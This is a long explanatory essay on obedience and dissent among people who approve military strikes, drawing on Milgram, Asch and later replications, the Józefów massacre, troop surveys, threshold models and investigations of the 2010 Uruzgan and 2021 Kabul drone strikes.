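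Milgram suggested that a written description might not have conveyed what the situation was like. That is probably part of the explanation, but people who watched through a one-way mirror and knew what was going on also underestimated how far the men would go. The students may have pictured a single decision to give someone 450 volts, whereas the participants made up to 30 decisions, each about a shock only 15 volts stronger than the last.

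The students were predicting what other people would do, so their mistake doesn't show that people misjudge themselves. Learning about Milgram doesn't seem to change people's predictions about themselves much. In later research, people who already knew about obedience experiments expected more obedience from others than uninformed people did, but not more from themselves. A lecture on Milgram may therefore leave officers more worried about their colleagues but no less confident that they would resist.

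### A letter for a stern experimenter

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) asked people what they themselves would do, and made it much easier for participants in their experiment to refuse than Milgram had. A stern, formally dressed experimenter told students at a Dutch university about a study in which six people in Rome had spent 24 hours unable to see or hear anything. The effects had included panic and hallucinations. He wanted to repeat the study, and asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement persuading others to take part, without mentioning the risks. A student who thought this was wrong could refuse, or report the study by ticking a box on an ethics committee form and dropping it in a mailbox.

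| | Students' prediction for themselves | Their prediction for a typical student | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 4% | 19% | 77% |
| Refused | 32% | 44% | 14% |
| Reported the experimenter | 64% | 37% | 9% |

The predictions came from 138 students and the behaviour from 149 others, so the table doesn't show individuals acting differently from how they said they would. But the two groups would have to be very different to explain a gap of 73 percentage points between predicted and actual obedience. The predictors expected other students to obey more often than they would themselves, but they still greatly underestimated obedience in both cases.

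These students had very little to lose by refusing. They weren't employees of the experimenter, and to report him they only had to tick a box and walk a short distance. Fear of serious punishment therefore can't be the main reason that so few refused or reported him. The researchers also found no significant differences in personality between those who obeyed, refused and reported, so the results offer little help to an agency that wants to screen for approvers who would say no. However, with only 21 refusers and 14 reporters, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

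This experiment is in one way closer to an approver's work than Milgram's is, because the student only had to produce words, and any harm would come later, to strangers, through somebody else's actions. Some students may have obeyed because they assumed the ethics committee would stop a dangerous study. An approver can make the same assumption about the lawyer who reviewed a strike earlier or the judge who will review a detention later.

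### Concern, silence and bad memory

People's poor predictions of their own behavior explain only part of the gap between what they say they would do and what they do. People who feel concerned about a danger in front of them often say nothing. In the second and third plank experiments, about half of the concerned participants stayed silent.

*Walking the Plank* also asked participants whether they had raised a concern, and compared their answers with what observers had recorded. In the second experiment, 23% misreported what they had done a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to claim they had spoken up when they hadn't than the reverse. In the third, 19% misreported, with a weaker lean in the same direction. Some may have counted a mild remark as raising a concern, and others may have preferred to remember themselves as people who speak up. Either way, asking soldiers whether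 they have ever objected to an order won't solve the problem with asking whether they would object.

The team had also considered ordering participants to approve future hazardous experiments, which is almost exactly what an approver does. They dropped the idea because they couldn't easily tell how risky participants thought the experiments were, and because approval would have no immediate consequences. An approver's superiors face a similar difficulty, since they can't tell from a signature alone whether the approver was untroubled or was worried and said nothing.

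### What was Milgram measuring?

Obedience in Milgram's experiments varied with the setup, so his famous 65% is not the natural rate of obedience that people often take it to be. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) notes that Milgram ran 24 versions of the experiment and that only some produced a clear majority who went to the end. When the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate to shock him, 30% went to the end. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about 21% did. An approver often works under conditions that favor obedience, far from the person who will get hurt and near the superior.

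*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) goes further and argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance, then presented the result as a discovery about human nature. If so, the experiment still shows that a well-designed situation can get most people to do something terrible, but not how often real situations do.

A more serious criticism is that participants may not have believed the shocks were real. The writer Gina Perry listened to about 140 of the recordings in Milgram's archives at Yale. In her book *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), she reported that the experimenter often improvised well beyond the four standard replies, so some "obedient" participants had resisted for longer than the published method suggests. In a later paper, Perry and three colleagues reanalysed an unpublished test of whether participants had believed in the shocks. According to PsyPost,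 most obedient participants on the recordings justified continuing by saying they didn't think the learner was really being harmed.

Milgram's participants may have seen through the trick, in which case they did nothing very bad. But people who think they have just electrocuted a stranger have an obvious motive to say afterwards that they never believed it. When Milgram asked participants how painful the last few shocks had been, on a scale that went up to 14, the average answer was 13.4. It's also hard to see why a man who thought the shocks were fake would tremble and dig his fingernails into his skin.

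Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined interviews that the experimenter held with 46 obedient and 45 defiant participants immediately after their sessions. The Psychologist reports that most doubted anyone had been seriously harmed. They could still have believed the shocks were agonising, because the experimenter had assured them that the shocks caused "no permanent tissue damage". I find this reading the most useful for thinking about officials, because it doesn't require them to be cruel or mindless. A superior often supplies the facts that make an order seem acceptable. For example, a caseworker may sincerely tell a survey that she would never send a sick man to detention, then sign the form because she has heard that the detention centre has good doctors.

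Milgram eventually settled on a different explanation, the "agentic state", in which people stop seeing themselves as responsible and act as instruments of an authority. Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Kathryn Millard reject this explanation in *Shock Treatment* (2015). They point out that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, knew what he was doing, believed in it and showed initiative. They argue that people go along with harmful orders when they identify with the cause, which for Milgram's volunteers was science. If they are right, soldiers who believe most in the mission would be the least likely to refuse, so a survey about refusal should also measure that belief.

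The evidence for this view is mixed. Hollander and Turowetz found little sign in the interviews that participants had continued out of commitment to science. The newer replications don't obviously support it either. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) made the experiment ethically tolerable by stopping at 150 volts, when the learner in that version first demands to be let out. At that point, 70% of participants were ready to go on. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) varied the location and justification of a similarly modified experiment. Neither made a significant difference, and obedience stayed close to Milgram's levels. If people obeyed because they revered science or a famous university, these changes should have affected obedience.

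These replications suggest that obedience hasn't faded since the 1960s, but researchers can't directly compare their percentages with Milgram's 65% because the replications stopped early. The Psychologist reported that in an earlier Polish experiment that also stopped early, 90% of participants went as far as the researchers allowed. Some of them would presumably have refused later. If Milgram had stopped his baseline experiment at 150 volts, all 14 participants who eventually refused would have counted as obedient.

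The most recent work on the recordings, by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, checked whether participants in 136 sessions followed all five steps for each shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever and read out the correct answer. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that no fully obedient participant followed all five throughout. They always pressed the lever, but in 48.4% of cases they skipped or spoiled another step, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Participants who eventually quit broke the procedure in 30.6% of cases before quitting.

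Some of that gap may reflect timing. Violations were rare early on and became common as the learner's protests grew, and people who quit left before that later part of the session. The recordings also can't show why people skipped steps. Still, the pattern ought to worry anyone who relies on an approver. Under stress, these men kept giving shocks but skipped the parts of the task that were supposed to justify them. An approver with a queue of targets might likewise stop opening the supporting files but keep clicking "approve".

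Participants who argued with the experimenter didn't always refuse to continue. Hollander studied the conversations of more than 100 participants and identified six ways they resisted, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*. Participants who finally complied had used some of the same methods as those who quit. A soldier who says he would object to an unlawful order may therefore be right, but he may still carry it out after objecting several times.

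### Whose action does it feel like?

If people under orders feel less responsible for what they do, someone who sincerely promises to refuse may feel less need to when the order comes. Asking people how responsible they felt isn't very informative, because anyone who has just hurt somebody has a reason to play down their part. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues therefore used an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. When people press a key voluntarily and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than when the movement is involuntary, so longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency.

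*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used this method with soldiers in Belgium. In some rounds, participants chose whether to give another person a real, painful shock in return for money. In others, the experimenter told them what to do. Orders lengthened the estimated delays among 39 civilian students, as earlier work had found, but made no significant difference among 38 junior officer cadets. It didn't matter whether the experimenter was an officer or a civilian.

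In a second study, orders also made no significant difference to the estimates of 28 junior cadets or 27 privates, but they lengthened those of 30 senior cadets. The researchers concluded that life as a subordinate weakens the sense of agency even when people choose freely, and that officer training may restore it. They considered whether cadets with a weak sense of agency had dropped out before becoming seniors, but the junior cadets who later left had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

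The conclusion about free choice needs some caution. Before comparing the groups, the researchers subtracted each participant's average from that person's estimates. The resulting scores measure how much orders changed people's sense of responsibility, but not how strong it was overall. A private who felt fully responsible in both conditions would get the same scores as one who felt responsible in neither. Brain recordings offer some independent support, because the senior cadets' brains responded more strongly to the tone than the privates' did, with or without orders. But the groups were small, and the study compared different people at different stages of training instead of following the same people throughout.

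Higher rank doesn't necessarily restore the sense of agency. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. They found a reduced sense of agency both in agents who followed orders and in commanders who had someone else deliver the shocks. An approver is partly both, since she answers to a superior and her signature sends someone else to act. It would be unsurprising if neither she nor anyone around her felt that the strike was theirs. But these experiments didn't measure disobedience, and nobody has shown that the longer delay estimates taken as a sign of reduced agency make a person less likely to refuse.

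### Józefów, July 1942

Researchers can't test in a laboratory whether people will kill. On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 outside the Polish village of Józefów. He commanded the German unit, which had nearly 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. He told them to round up the village's Jews, send the men of working age to a camp, and shoot the women, children and elderly. Unusually, he then said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out.

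About a dozen men did. By evening the battalion had shot at least 1,500 people.

More men avoided the killing once it had started. Some asked their sergeants for another job after shooting a few people. Others hid, kept searching houses they had already searched, or deliberately missed. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the day from interrogations of the policemen in the 1960s. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), he estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads got out of shooting in ways like these, while at least 80% kept shooting.

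Browning attributes the men's participation largely to group pressure. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and looked weak in front of them. Most of those who did step out said they were too weak to kill, which avoided accusing the others of murder. Browning also cites deference to authority, careerism and years of anti-Jewish propaganda, but he thinks men in many other societies could have done the same.

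Daniel Goldhagen studied many of the same records for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and disagreed with Browning. He argued that the policemen killed because they shared a German antisemitism that made killing Jews seem right, citing their cruelty, the photographs they took, and how readily they volunteered for later killings. He also discounted testimony in which the men excused themselves. That is a reasonable precaution with murder suspects, but Browning objected that it removes much of the evidence that could count against Goldhagen's theory.

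If Browning is right, many of these men might have said in 1938 that they would never shoot a child, and meant it. If Goldhagen is right, a survey that asked specifically about Jews might have predicted their behaviour fairly well, because they wouldn't have thought the order was wrong. Nobody asked them, so we can't use the case to measure how far people's actions differ from what they said they would do. It does show that permission to refuse isn't enough to make refusal common, and that quiet evasion can be much more common than open refusal. The men who evaded the order avoided shooting, but the massacre still went ahead. An approver who dislikes strikes may find it similarly easy to swap shifts rather than refuse.

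### What American troops say

Soldiers today give much more encouraging answers in surveys. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US service members and released the first results in August 2025. It found that 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even if ordered to violate them (UMass Amherst, 2025). A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

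The lab also asked troops to describe in their own words when they would disobey a superior. Just over 40% gave specific examples, according to the researchers' article in the Kiowa County Press, *Just follow orders or obey the law?* The most common example was harming civilians, which 26% mentioned. Another 15% gave examples such as torturing prisoners or harming US troops. The lack of specific examples from the rest is not very alarming, because a soldier who writes only "I'd disobey if illegal" hasn't agreed to harm civilians.

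The 80% figure measures what troops know about their duty and doesn't predict whether they would disobey an unlawful order. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls whether they would actually disobey "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*, another version of the researchers' article, notes that troops aren't trained in legal nuances and are heavily conditioned to obey, yet can be prosecuted for obeying a "manifestly unlawful" order.

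The experiments give good reason to expect fewer soldiers to refuse than say they would, but we can't use them to estimate how many fewer. In the Dutch experiment, 96% of students said they wouldn't obey, and 23% of participants disobeyed. There is no reason to expect the same ratio among soldiers, so we shouldn't use it to discount the 80%. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse some orders, which might make refusal more likely, and they can go to prison for wrongly refusing others, which might make it less likely.

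The survey is also about a different kind of order from the ones many approvers will face. One respondent wrote that an order would be "obviously unlawful if it involved harming civilians". That is true of an order to shoot a child in the street, but the laws of war allow some attacks that commanders expect to kill civilians, provided the deaths aren't excessive compared with the military advantage. An approver will more often see a building, a name and an estimate of four civilian deaths, with a note that a lawyer has approved the strike. Someone who would certainly refuse to shoot a child may not see that strike as something to refuse.

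Surveys are more useful for measuring whether the conditions for refusal exist than for predicting how many people will refuse. A soldier who doesn't know that she may refuse an unlawful order is unlikely to refuse it on legal grounds, so a fall from 80% to 40% in the share of soldiers who know this would be a bad sign, even if nobody could estimate how many refusals would be lost. Surveys can also show which orders troops recognise as wrong without prompting, and whether a course has changed that. To predict what approvers would do, an army would learn more by including a plainly unlawful target in a routine exercise, without warning, and counting how many of them signed.

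## What changes when one other person refuses first?

An army that ran such an exercise would probably get a different count if the approvers could see one another refuse. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the last switch when they faced the experimenter alone, but only 4 of 40 did when two fellow teachers quit first. The psychologist Solomon Asch had already found that a single ally can make people much less likely to conform, even when nobody is giving orders.

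### One student against the room

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes seating seven to nine male students in a classroom and asking them to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People working alone get this wrong less than 1% of the time. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student spoke near the end, after hearing most of the others.

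The 123 students tested this way gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time in those rounds. About a quarter never went along with the group, while some nearly always did. Some of those who went along decided they must be wrong. Others suspected that everyone was just copying the first speaker, but they still gave the same answer.

Group size mattered only up to a point. Students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but 15 opponents had no more influence than three. An approver who opens a file with three signatures already on it may therefore feel about as much pressure to sign as she would with a dozen.

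Asch then gave each student a partner who answered correctly, and errors fell to a quarter of their previous level. FORRT's *Conformity*, a summary from a project that tracks replications, gives a lower error rate of 5%. The students felt warmly towards the partner but denied that he was the reason they had stood firm.

The partner's help didn't last if he changed sides. In one version he answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 students resisted the group completely. Then he joined the majority, and the students began to give in about as often as those who had never had a partner. In another version he left for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose again, but less sharply.

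Later experiments have confirmed that a unanimous group has this influence. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader found an error rate of 33% among students in Switzerland, and 25% when students were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. A 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina found a rate of 35.4%, according to FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*. Asch's figure may be a little high, since an older analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

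Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, which are closer to an approver's work because measurement can't settle them. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. The researchers didn't give any participant an ally, so their results don't show whether having one helps.

### When two teachers quit

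Milgram (1965), in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, tested the effect of allies when refusing meant disobeying an authority and obeying seemed to hurt someone. Asch's students had faced neither condition. In Milgram's experiment, three teachers shared the work. One read the questions, another said whether each answer was right, and the volunteer gave the shocks. The first two were actors. One quit at 150 volts and the other at 210, and each time the experimenter told whoever was left to continue. Thirty-six of the 40 volunteers eventually refused.

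*The Obedience Experiments*, a book chapter on Milgram's many variations, also describes the opposite case, in which a peer pressed the levers while the volunteer did a secondary task. In that version, 37 of 40 volunteers stayed to the end, more than in any other. An approver's job resembles both pressing the levers, because her consent is necessary, and doing the secondary task, because somebody else drops the bomb.

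Burger's partial replication is the main reason to doubt that one refusal is enough. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, volunteers who first saw another teacher refuse to go on obeyed about as often (63% of 30) as those who hadn't (70% of 40). With so few people, the results are compatible with anything from a rise in obedience of 16 percentage points to a fall of 29.

Two other things could explain the conflict. Burger's single refuser quit at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to be let out, and may have seemed squeamish. Burger also stopped everyone at 150 volts, so a volunteer who would have followed the refuser's example at 165 volts counted as obedient. Still, Burger's study is the closer test of a single refusal, and it found no clear benefit. The evidence that one ally helps comes mainly from Asch, whose students had no order to disobey.

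The refuser's rank may matter more than the number of refusers. In another of Milgram's variations, two experimenters gave contradictory orders, and none of the 20 volunteers continued to the highest shock. One officer openly saying stop might therefore help an approver more than several colleagues doing the same.

### Groups that could talk

Milgram's volunteers could watch their allies but couldn't really plan with them, because the allies were following a script. William Gamson, Bruce Fireman and Steven Rytina gave real participants a chance to plan together in the experiment behind their book *Encounters with Unjust Authority* (1982).

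A fictitious consultancy paid groups of strangers to discuss a legal case on camera. In the case, an oil company had dropped a petrol station manager who was living with a woman he wasn't married to. The coordinator told some participants, and later all of them, to argue as if the man's behaviour offended them. He then asked them to sign affidavits allowing the consultancy to use the recordings in court.

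Everyone refused to sign in 16 of the 33 groups, and most people refused in another nine. The researchers had planned to test 80 groups but stopped early because participants found the experience so stressful.

Before any refusals, participants asked what the recordings were for and whether the court would know that these weren't their real views. Groups that later refused had tended to agree openly, before the coordinator produced the affidavits, that something unfair was going on. The researchers didn't test people alone for comparison, so we can't tell how many would have refused without the group. Signing a false statement also differs from giving shocks, and a participant might refuse partly to avoid legal trouble.

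### Why does an ally help?

A junior who sees a colleague refuse might conclude that refusing is right, or realize that it's possible. The refusal might let the two of them share the blame, or it might help just by breaking the group's unanimity, so the junior is no longer the only one who disagrees.

Asch used a partner who was also wrong to separate the effect of hearing the right answer from the effect of not being the only dissenter. When the group chose a moderately wrong line and the partner chose an even worse one, students' errors dropped to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner. The partner's answer gave students no useful information about the line, but it showed them that they could disagree with the group.

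Vernon Allen and John Levine ran a similar experiment in 1971 with a partner who wore thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines very well. The partner still reduced conformity, according to the textbook chapter *Conformity*, published by Macmillan. But he helped less than a partner with good eyesight did, so information seems to matter too.

The kind of dissent also matters. When Asch's group chose the worst line and the partner chose one that was wrong but closer, errors fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate, like the partner's. A colleague who objects to a strike by proposing a smaller bomb might similarly lead others to approve the smaller bomb.

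Seeing that dissent is possible doesn't seem to be enough to make people dissent. Students whose partner switched to the majority had already seen him disagree with it six times without harm, and had usually done so themselves. Seeing this may matter more when an experimenter has just said "You have no other choice." Milgram suggested that the confederates who quit gave volunteers the idea of defying the experimenter and showed them that little would happen if they did.

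Shared blame is harder to isolate because none of these experiments varied it alone. It can't explain much in Asch's experiment, where nobody got hurt. In his own experiment, Milgram thought the others' quitting might even have concentrated the blame on the volunteer, who was then the only person still giving shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* describes a more transparent method, in which participants know that the shocks are real, and suggests using it to study the influence of a supporting group.

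### Ten approvers and one transfer

Even if refusals encourage more refusals, they may not spread far. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why with a simple model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot of 100 people, but the model works just as well for a team of ten approvers.

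Suppose the ten approvers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The approver with a threshold of 0 refuses without any encouragement. That refusal is enough for the approver with a threshold of 1, their two refusals are enough for the next, and this continues until all ten refuse.

Now suppose the approver with a threshold of 1 transfers to another unit, and the replacement has a threshold of 2. The first approver still refuses, but nobody else will refuse after seeing just one refusal.

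Let R(t) be the number who have refused by round t, and let F(x) be the number of people with a threshold of x or less. Then R(t + 1) = F(R(t)), and refusals stop spreading when F(R) = R.

| Refusals so far, x | F(x), original team | F(x), after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

The second team stops at one refusal, though a second refusal would have led the other eight people to refuse too. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A commander comparing the two teams might see a mutiny in one and a lone troublemaker in the other, even though the teams differ by only one person. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what their group does, and a team that approves everything may include several people who would prefer to refuse.

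Real people don't follow thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people sometimes act too early or fail to act when their threshold was met. This made the outcome less sensitive to one missing person, because somebody else might act by chance instead. Sensitivity fell much more in larger groups, so a small team could still depend heavily on one early refuser.

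### Refusals that nobody sees

An approver can't respond to a refusal she doesn't know about. If none of the ten can see the others' decisions, each sees zero refusals, so only the approver with a threshold of 0 refuses and the transfer makes no difference. The same thing happens if the software sends rejected targets to someone else without showing that they were rejected. If it displays colleagues' approvals but hides their rejections, an approver may wrongly think her colleagues are unanimous.

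Talking could lead to refusals that watching others would not. Two approvers may each be willing to refuse if the other does. In Granovetter's model, both wait and neither refuses. In a later model by Michael Chwe, outlined in University of Illinois lecture slides, people can act on what they know about each other's thresholds. If the two approvers have talked, each knows the other is ready, and they can refuse together.

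Making every decision visible can spread approvals as well as refusals. Hearing the others answer first led Asch's students into errors. It might be better for each approver to record a judgement privately, then see how colleagues judged the same case and have a chance to withdraw consent.

### Allies with careers to lose

The difference in stakes is a good objection to applying the laboratory results directly. Asch's students risked only embarrassment, and Milgram's volunteers kept their money if they quit, but an approver and her ally could each lose a promotion or face a disciplinary charge.

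Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it, since being one of a few strikers is risky when your job is insecure. In the original team of ten, adding 1 to everyone's threshold leaves nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody refuses.

But when refusing carries career risk, allies can also help in a way they didn't in the laboratory, by making it safer to refuse. In Granovetter's riot model, each person's chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Approvers may likewise be safer refusing together if their superiors can't easily replace or punish all of them. One ally would then be less likely to be enough, but several might help more than the experiments suggest.

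The effect of a first refusal depends heavily on what happens to the person who refuses. In Milgram's experiment, those who quit sat down elsewhere in the room and weren't punished. If guards had taken them away in handcuffs, the volunteers would have learned that refusing was dangerous.

According to Browning, when Major Trapp offered to excuse men from the shooting at Józefów in 1942, one policeman stepped forward, and his company commander began to berate him. Trapp cut the commander off and took the man under his protection. The other ten or twelve men stepped forward only after that.

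## What happened to junior analysts' doubts before mistaken air strikes?

An analyst who doubts an air strike may be on another continent from the commander, typing into a chat window that someone else reads, and may never learn whether the commander heard. The policeman who stepped forward at Józefów, by contrast, was facing the man who had given the order. Three mistaken US strikes, in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2021 and in Iran in 2026, show where such doubts can get lost. In all three, the commanders seem to have thought they were hitting fighters, so the doubts were attempts to correct an error, which ought to be easier than refusing an order.

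### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan troops were in Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, while a Predator drone followed three vehicles a few kilometres away. The ground commander thought the vehicles were bringing insurgents to attack him, but they held more than 30 civilians. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

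At Hurlburt Field in Florida, video analysts called screeners watched the drone's video and typed what they saw into a chat room. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the drone crew's mission coordinator read the messages out to the pilot and the sensor operator, who worked the camera. The pilot decided what to radio to an air controller who was with the ground commander. The screeners couldn't talk to the controller or hear what the pilot told him.

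Major General Timothy McHale led the military's investigation. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), Derek Gregory uses McHale's evidence and the crew's transcript to reconstruct what each person said.

| Time | What the screeners reported | How the crew reacted | What the pilot radioed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0536–0538 | One child, then two, near an SUV | "I don't think they have kids out at this hour" | "Two possible children" |
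| 0540–0541 | A man helped a child into the SUV | Thought they saw a scuffle in the pickup | Possible use of human shields |
| From 0710 | The vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be flanking | "May be flanking, too soon to tell" | Nothing about the screeners' view |
| After 0730 | Two possible children, later one adolescent | About 12 years old | "Early teens", then one adolescent |

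The screeners didn't hedge their first reports of children. Those messages didn't include the word "possible" when an intelligence sergeant read the chat log to McHale's team, though the sergeant later insisted that everything had been "possible" before the strike. The pilot, who had complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles, seems to have added the word. He told McHale that the crew used it when screeners reported something the crew wasn't sure about. This honestly expressed his own doubt, but it hid the screeners' confidence. The ground commander couldn't tell that one group had seen children and another didn't believe it.

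The screeners were less forceful about what their observations meant. In the messages Gregory quotes, they never suggest that the people in the vehicles might be families or that nobody should fire. They came closest to a challenge when the vehicles turned west and the crew wondered whether the vehicles were circling to attack from the side. The lead screener wrote that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", blue forces being the Americans and their allies. The mission coordinator replied that jets had frightened the drivers earlier.

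The crew dismissed the screeners' view, and the pilot never passed it on. One of the analysts complained to McHale that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way". The pilot said he had made the most conservative call, meaning the one that kept the troops on the ground safe. He may well have believed that, though the transcript also shows the crew looking forward to the strike.

The missing message concerned the ground commander's most important mistake, which was to think the vehicles would reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. They had moved farther away, from about 5.5 km from Khod at the start to about 15 km when the helicopters hit them. But the screeners' opinion might not have changed his mind, because he had also heard intercepted radio talk about fighters gathering, and his men had reported women and children leaving nearby villages, as people often did before an attack.

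News of the children reached the ground, but by then it no longer seemed like a reason to stop. When the pilot said "early teens", the air controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The screeners had accepted the older age themselves. They had also reported some possible weapons and no women, though women were in the vehicles, so even a commander who trusted them completely would have been misled about who was travelling.

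McHale judged the crew more harshly. He found that they had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. His finding fits the transcript if the commander counted the adolescent as a fighter.

### The lawyer in Kandahar

A different objection went much higher up the hierarchy. The Special Forces operations centre at Kandahar was also watching the drone's video. An officer who came on duty there at 0735 saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod. He wasn't sure the rules allowed a strike, so he fetched the unit's lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, earlier than procedure required.

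Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a sergeant measured 12.8 km. Meanwhile, Colonel Gus Benton had phoned Lieutenant Colonel Petit, the commander at Kandahar, from a higher headquarters and made it clear that he wanted the vehicles hit. Benton believed they were still heading for Khod. He later admitted that he hadn't consulted a map and had missed the direction indicator on the video.

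Cowan told Petit there weren't sufficient grounds for an air strike. He had seen no hostile act or sign of hostile intent, and children were probably present. He recommended a show of force instead. Rather than simply obey Benton, Petit agreed to have Apache helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

A captain had helped persuade a lieutenant colonel not to do what a colonel wanted. But the ground commander, who had the authority to order the strike himself, didn't know about the new plan. His team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach him, staff in Kandahar would have had to message the Predator crew, have the pilot radio the air controller, and wait for the commander to turn on his phone.

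He said he had told Kandahar between 0820 and 0830 that he was about to let the helicopters attack. Investigators couldn't confirm this because the transcripts they received of his reports stopped at 0650. The officer who had fetched Cowan said Kandahar would have stopped the strike if it had known.

Cowan's testimony wasn't entirely consistent, since he also told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an "imminent threat" throughout. But the agreement to stop and search them is good evidence that Petit took the objection seriously. An earlier failure may have mattered more. The overnight captain, who had been in the post for three weeks and had little training, knew about the reported children but didn't wake any senior officer. If he had woken one at 0540, Cowan might have had more than two extra hours.

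General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the US and NATO forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. He also ordered training with standardised terminology. The new terms could help a little, because "flanking" already implies that the people in a vehicle are hostile, but they wouldn't have given the screeners a way to reach the ground commander.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, near the end of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, American forces watched a white Toyota Corolla drive around Kabul for eight hours. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence suggested that another attack was imminent. The strike cell concluded that the Corolla's driver was preparing it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A drone strike on his car killed ten civilians,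 seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said interviewed 29 people for the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* gives examples of ordinary behavior that looked suspicious, such as picking up a laptop bag or driving a very common kind of car. Said acknowledged that the military never found the Corolla it should have been following.

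He also concluded that the people directly involved had genuinely believed they were facing an imminent threat. If so, perhaps nobody in the strike cell had doubts that they kept quiet because of rank. We can't be sure, because the full investigation is classified and people who have just helped to kill seven children have good reason to stress their sincerity.

Said told a press briefing that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike, but he stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time. Someone who spent those two minutes looking only for children might have noticed the child, but people watching for a bomber were much less likely to.

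Analysts outside the strike cell also had relevant information. CNN reported in September 2021 that the CIA had warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children in the car, but only seconds before the missile hit, when even the bluntest warning would probably have been useless. In January 2023, The New York Times described records of a military investigation that it had sued to obtain. Investigators had mentioned another drone, outside military control, that was also following the car, and the newspaper confirmed that the CIA was operating it.

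The same records show that doubts spread more quickly after the strike. Military analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes and assessed within about three hours that at least three children were dead. Officials still later called it a "righteous strike" in public, and the military changed its account only after journalists investigated.

### Would a red team have helped?

Said proposed placing a red team, a group whose job is to question the cell's conclusions, with a strike cell. A member might ask what Ahmadi's day would look like if he were an aid worker, and what the cell had seen him do that an aid worker wouldn't.

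Doubts should be socially easier to raise when raising them is somebody's job, as with the timekeeper Harmer recommended after Elaine Bromiley's death. A red team's questions are less insulting than a colleague's unexpected objection because everyone knows the red team has to ask them. There was also plenty of time for questions during the eight hours of surveillance.

Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, gave The Intercept two reasons for caution. The first was that people are primed to see a car bomb when their superiors have told them to expect one. That would also apply to a red team that had heard the same briefing, so it might help to let its members watch the video before they hear the cell's theory. Zenko's second reason was that the military had received recommendations like Said's many times before, and that they did not address the underlying problem of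 bad intelligence.

The Uruzgan case also suggests that a red team would be much more useful if it could put a strike on hold until the commander had answered its question. The screeners there were already supposed to give the crew expert assessments, and Cowan was supposed to assess whether a strike was lawful. Both raised good objections, but neither could make the ground commander wait.

That power would carry a risk. If the Corolla had been carrying a bomb to a crowded airport, a delay of a few minutes to answer questions could have led to many deaths. A sensible rule might let the red team delay a strike for longer when the supposed threat is hours away, as it was in Uruzgan by some estimates.

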